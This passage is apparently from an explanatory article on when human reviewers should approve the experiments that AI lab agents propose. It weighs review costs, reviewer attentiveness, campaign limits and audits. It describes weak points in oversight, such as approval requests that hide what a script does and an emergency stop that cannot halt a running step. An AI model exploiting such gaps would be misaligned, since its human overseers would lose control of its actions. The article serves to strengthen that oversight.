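None of these people or models was reviewing chemistry, and the 0.97 assumes that testers approved safe commands as often as ordinary users approve all commands. Still, the table suggests that whether review saves money can depend on how attentive the reviewer is. The $50 per review is also far too high for a language model. At $1, the models in SoundnessBench would bring the cost down to about $7,300.

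A laboratory can measure f for its own staff. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer approves 5 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 49 percent. The paper also recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and choosing people who do not benefit if a proposal goes ahead. For example, a student who needs one more result for a thesis would be a poor choice to approve an experiment that might provide it.

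### Reasons to ask less often

Waiting for approval can be a bigger drawback than the time the reviewer spends. If a measurement takes 15 minutes and each approval takes an hour to arrive, the instrument sits idle four-fifths of the time. The Toronto agent could work through the night only because nobody had to approve each sample.

Many experiments are also too cheap to be worth reviewing. If a measurement costs $5 and half of the proposals are workable, the discerning reviewer would be worth $1.75 per proposal, which pays for about a minute of a chemist's time at $100 an hour.

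Failures can be useful, too. SynAgent made its two biggest advances in experiments that it had expected to fail, and a reviewer looking for good films might have rejected both. If a failed run yields information worth v, the condition for review to save money becomes

r < (C − v)(1 − p)(s − f)

When the information is worth half the cost of the run, review is worth half as much.

Reviewers may also reject good ideas for being unfamiliar, so s may be much lower for unusual proposals than for ordinary ones. A rejected proposal produces no result, so nobody finds out if the reviewer was wrong. A laboratory could estimate s by running a few rejected proposals, chosen at random from those that are safe.

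### Reasons to ask more often

The same condition covers damage to equipment. If an unworkable proposal adds an expected loss of d to the cost of the run, C − v becomes C + d − v. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrecking a $500,000 instrument adds $500 per unworkable run, which would double the value of review for a $500 experiment.

Any proposal that could injure someone, for example by releasing a toxic gas, needs a competent person's approval, even if the review costs more than it saves and the chemistry would work perfectly. The Toronto system's checks control whether a request reaches the instrument, but the system does not assess chemical hazards. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a separate safety agent to assess them before anyone approves a campaign.

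Review is also more worthwhile when samples are scarce or tests are long. The Fritz Haber Institute's *Not humans or robots, but humans and robots* (2025) points out that testing is usually the slowest part of catalyst research, because chemists have to watch a catalyst degrade over a long period. Faster robots do little to shorten that wait. A reviewer therefore saves far more time by preventing a pointless month-long test than by preventing a failed injection.

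Poor calibration is another reason to require human approval. When an agent's stated probabilities carry little information, as in Sehwag and colleagues' tests, they are a poor basis for choosing which proposals a person should review. If they reliably separated good proposals from bad ones, staff could review only the doubtful ones.

### What the reviewer needs to see

| | Approving each run | Approving a campaign's limits | Auditing afterwards |
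|---|---|---|---|
| Best suited to | Hazardous, expensive or irreversible experiments | Many cheap, similar experiments | Checking conclusions before anyone builds on them |
| What the reviewer must see | Exact amounts, temperatures and equipment movements, the hazards, the raw data behind the proposal, and the predicted result with its probability | The goal and criterion for success, allowed materials and ranges, total budget, analysis methods, and conditions for stopping | Raw measurements, every tool call and refusal, discarded results, and any change to the limits |
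| Main weakness | Delay and fatigue | One bad assumption can affect every run | Too late to prevent waste or harm |

A request for approval has to show what will happen, and a command alone often doesn't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about coding agents and files, and found 31 in which the approval request was uninformative. A request to run a short setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. In a laboratory, a request to "run protocol 7" likewise doesn't show what the protocol will do. The simulator that Wang and colleagues built for trapped-ion experiments lists each voltage and pulse before a script runs, and a similar list of volumes and temperatures would give a chemist something to check. The list should also show what is missing, since the expert who used AutoLabs didn't notice that stirring steps had been left out.

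When people approve a campaign, they also approve how the agent will judge its results. MatClaw's first attempt at a potential would have passed a review of its budget and software, but a specialist who saw "one picosecond per temperature" could have stopped it. Yan's results suggest that the limits should settle as many decisions as possible in advance, because a limit that requires the agent to ask a person brings back the repeated requests that campaign approval was meant to avoid.

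An audit can catch errors that nobody could have seen before the experiment ran. People found the A-Lab's false conductivity for sample 180 in an audit, but only after the agent had used it to plan other experiments. Audits therefore have to be frequent enough to limit how many later runs depend on a mistake.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that human approval of every action is already becoming hard to sustain, and lists alternatives that include reviewing plans, flagging irreversible actions and having agents report uncertainty. A laboratory could approve a campaign's limits once, have the software pause for human review when a result is surprising or a step can't be undone, and audit a sample of the other steps. The Toronto team has not yet tested such a pause, and did not use the emergency stop during the campaign. The stop blocks new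 submissions but does not interrupt an injection already under way, which is harmless for a seven-minute measurement but would not be for a furnace or a reactor.
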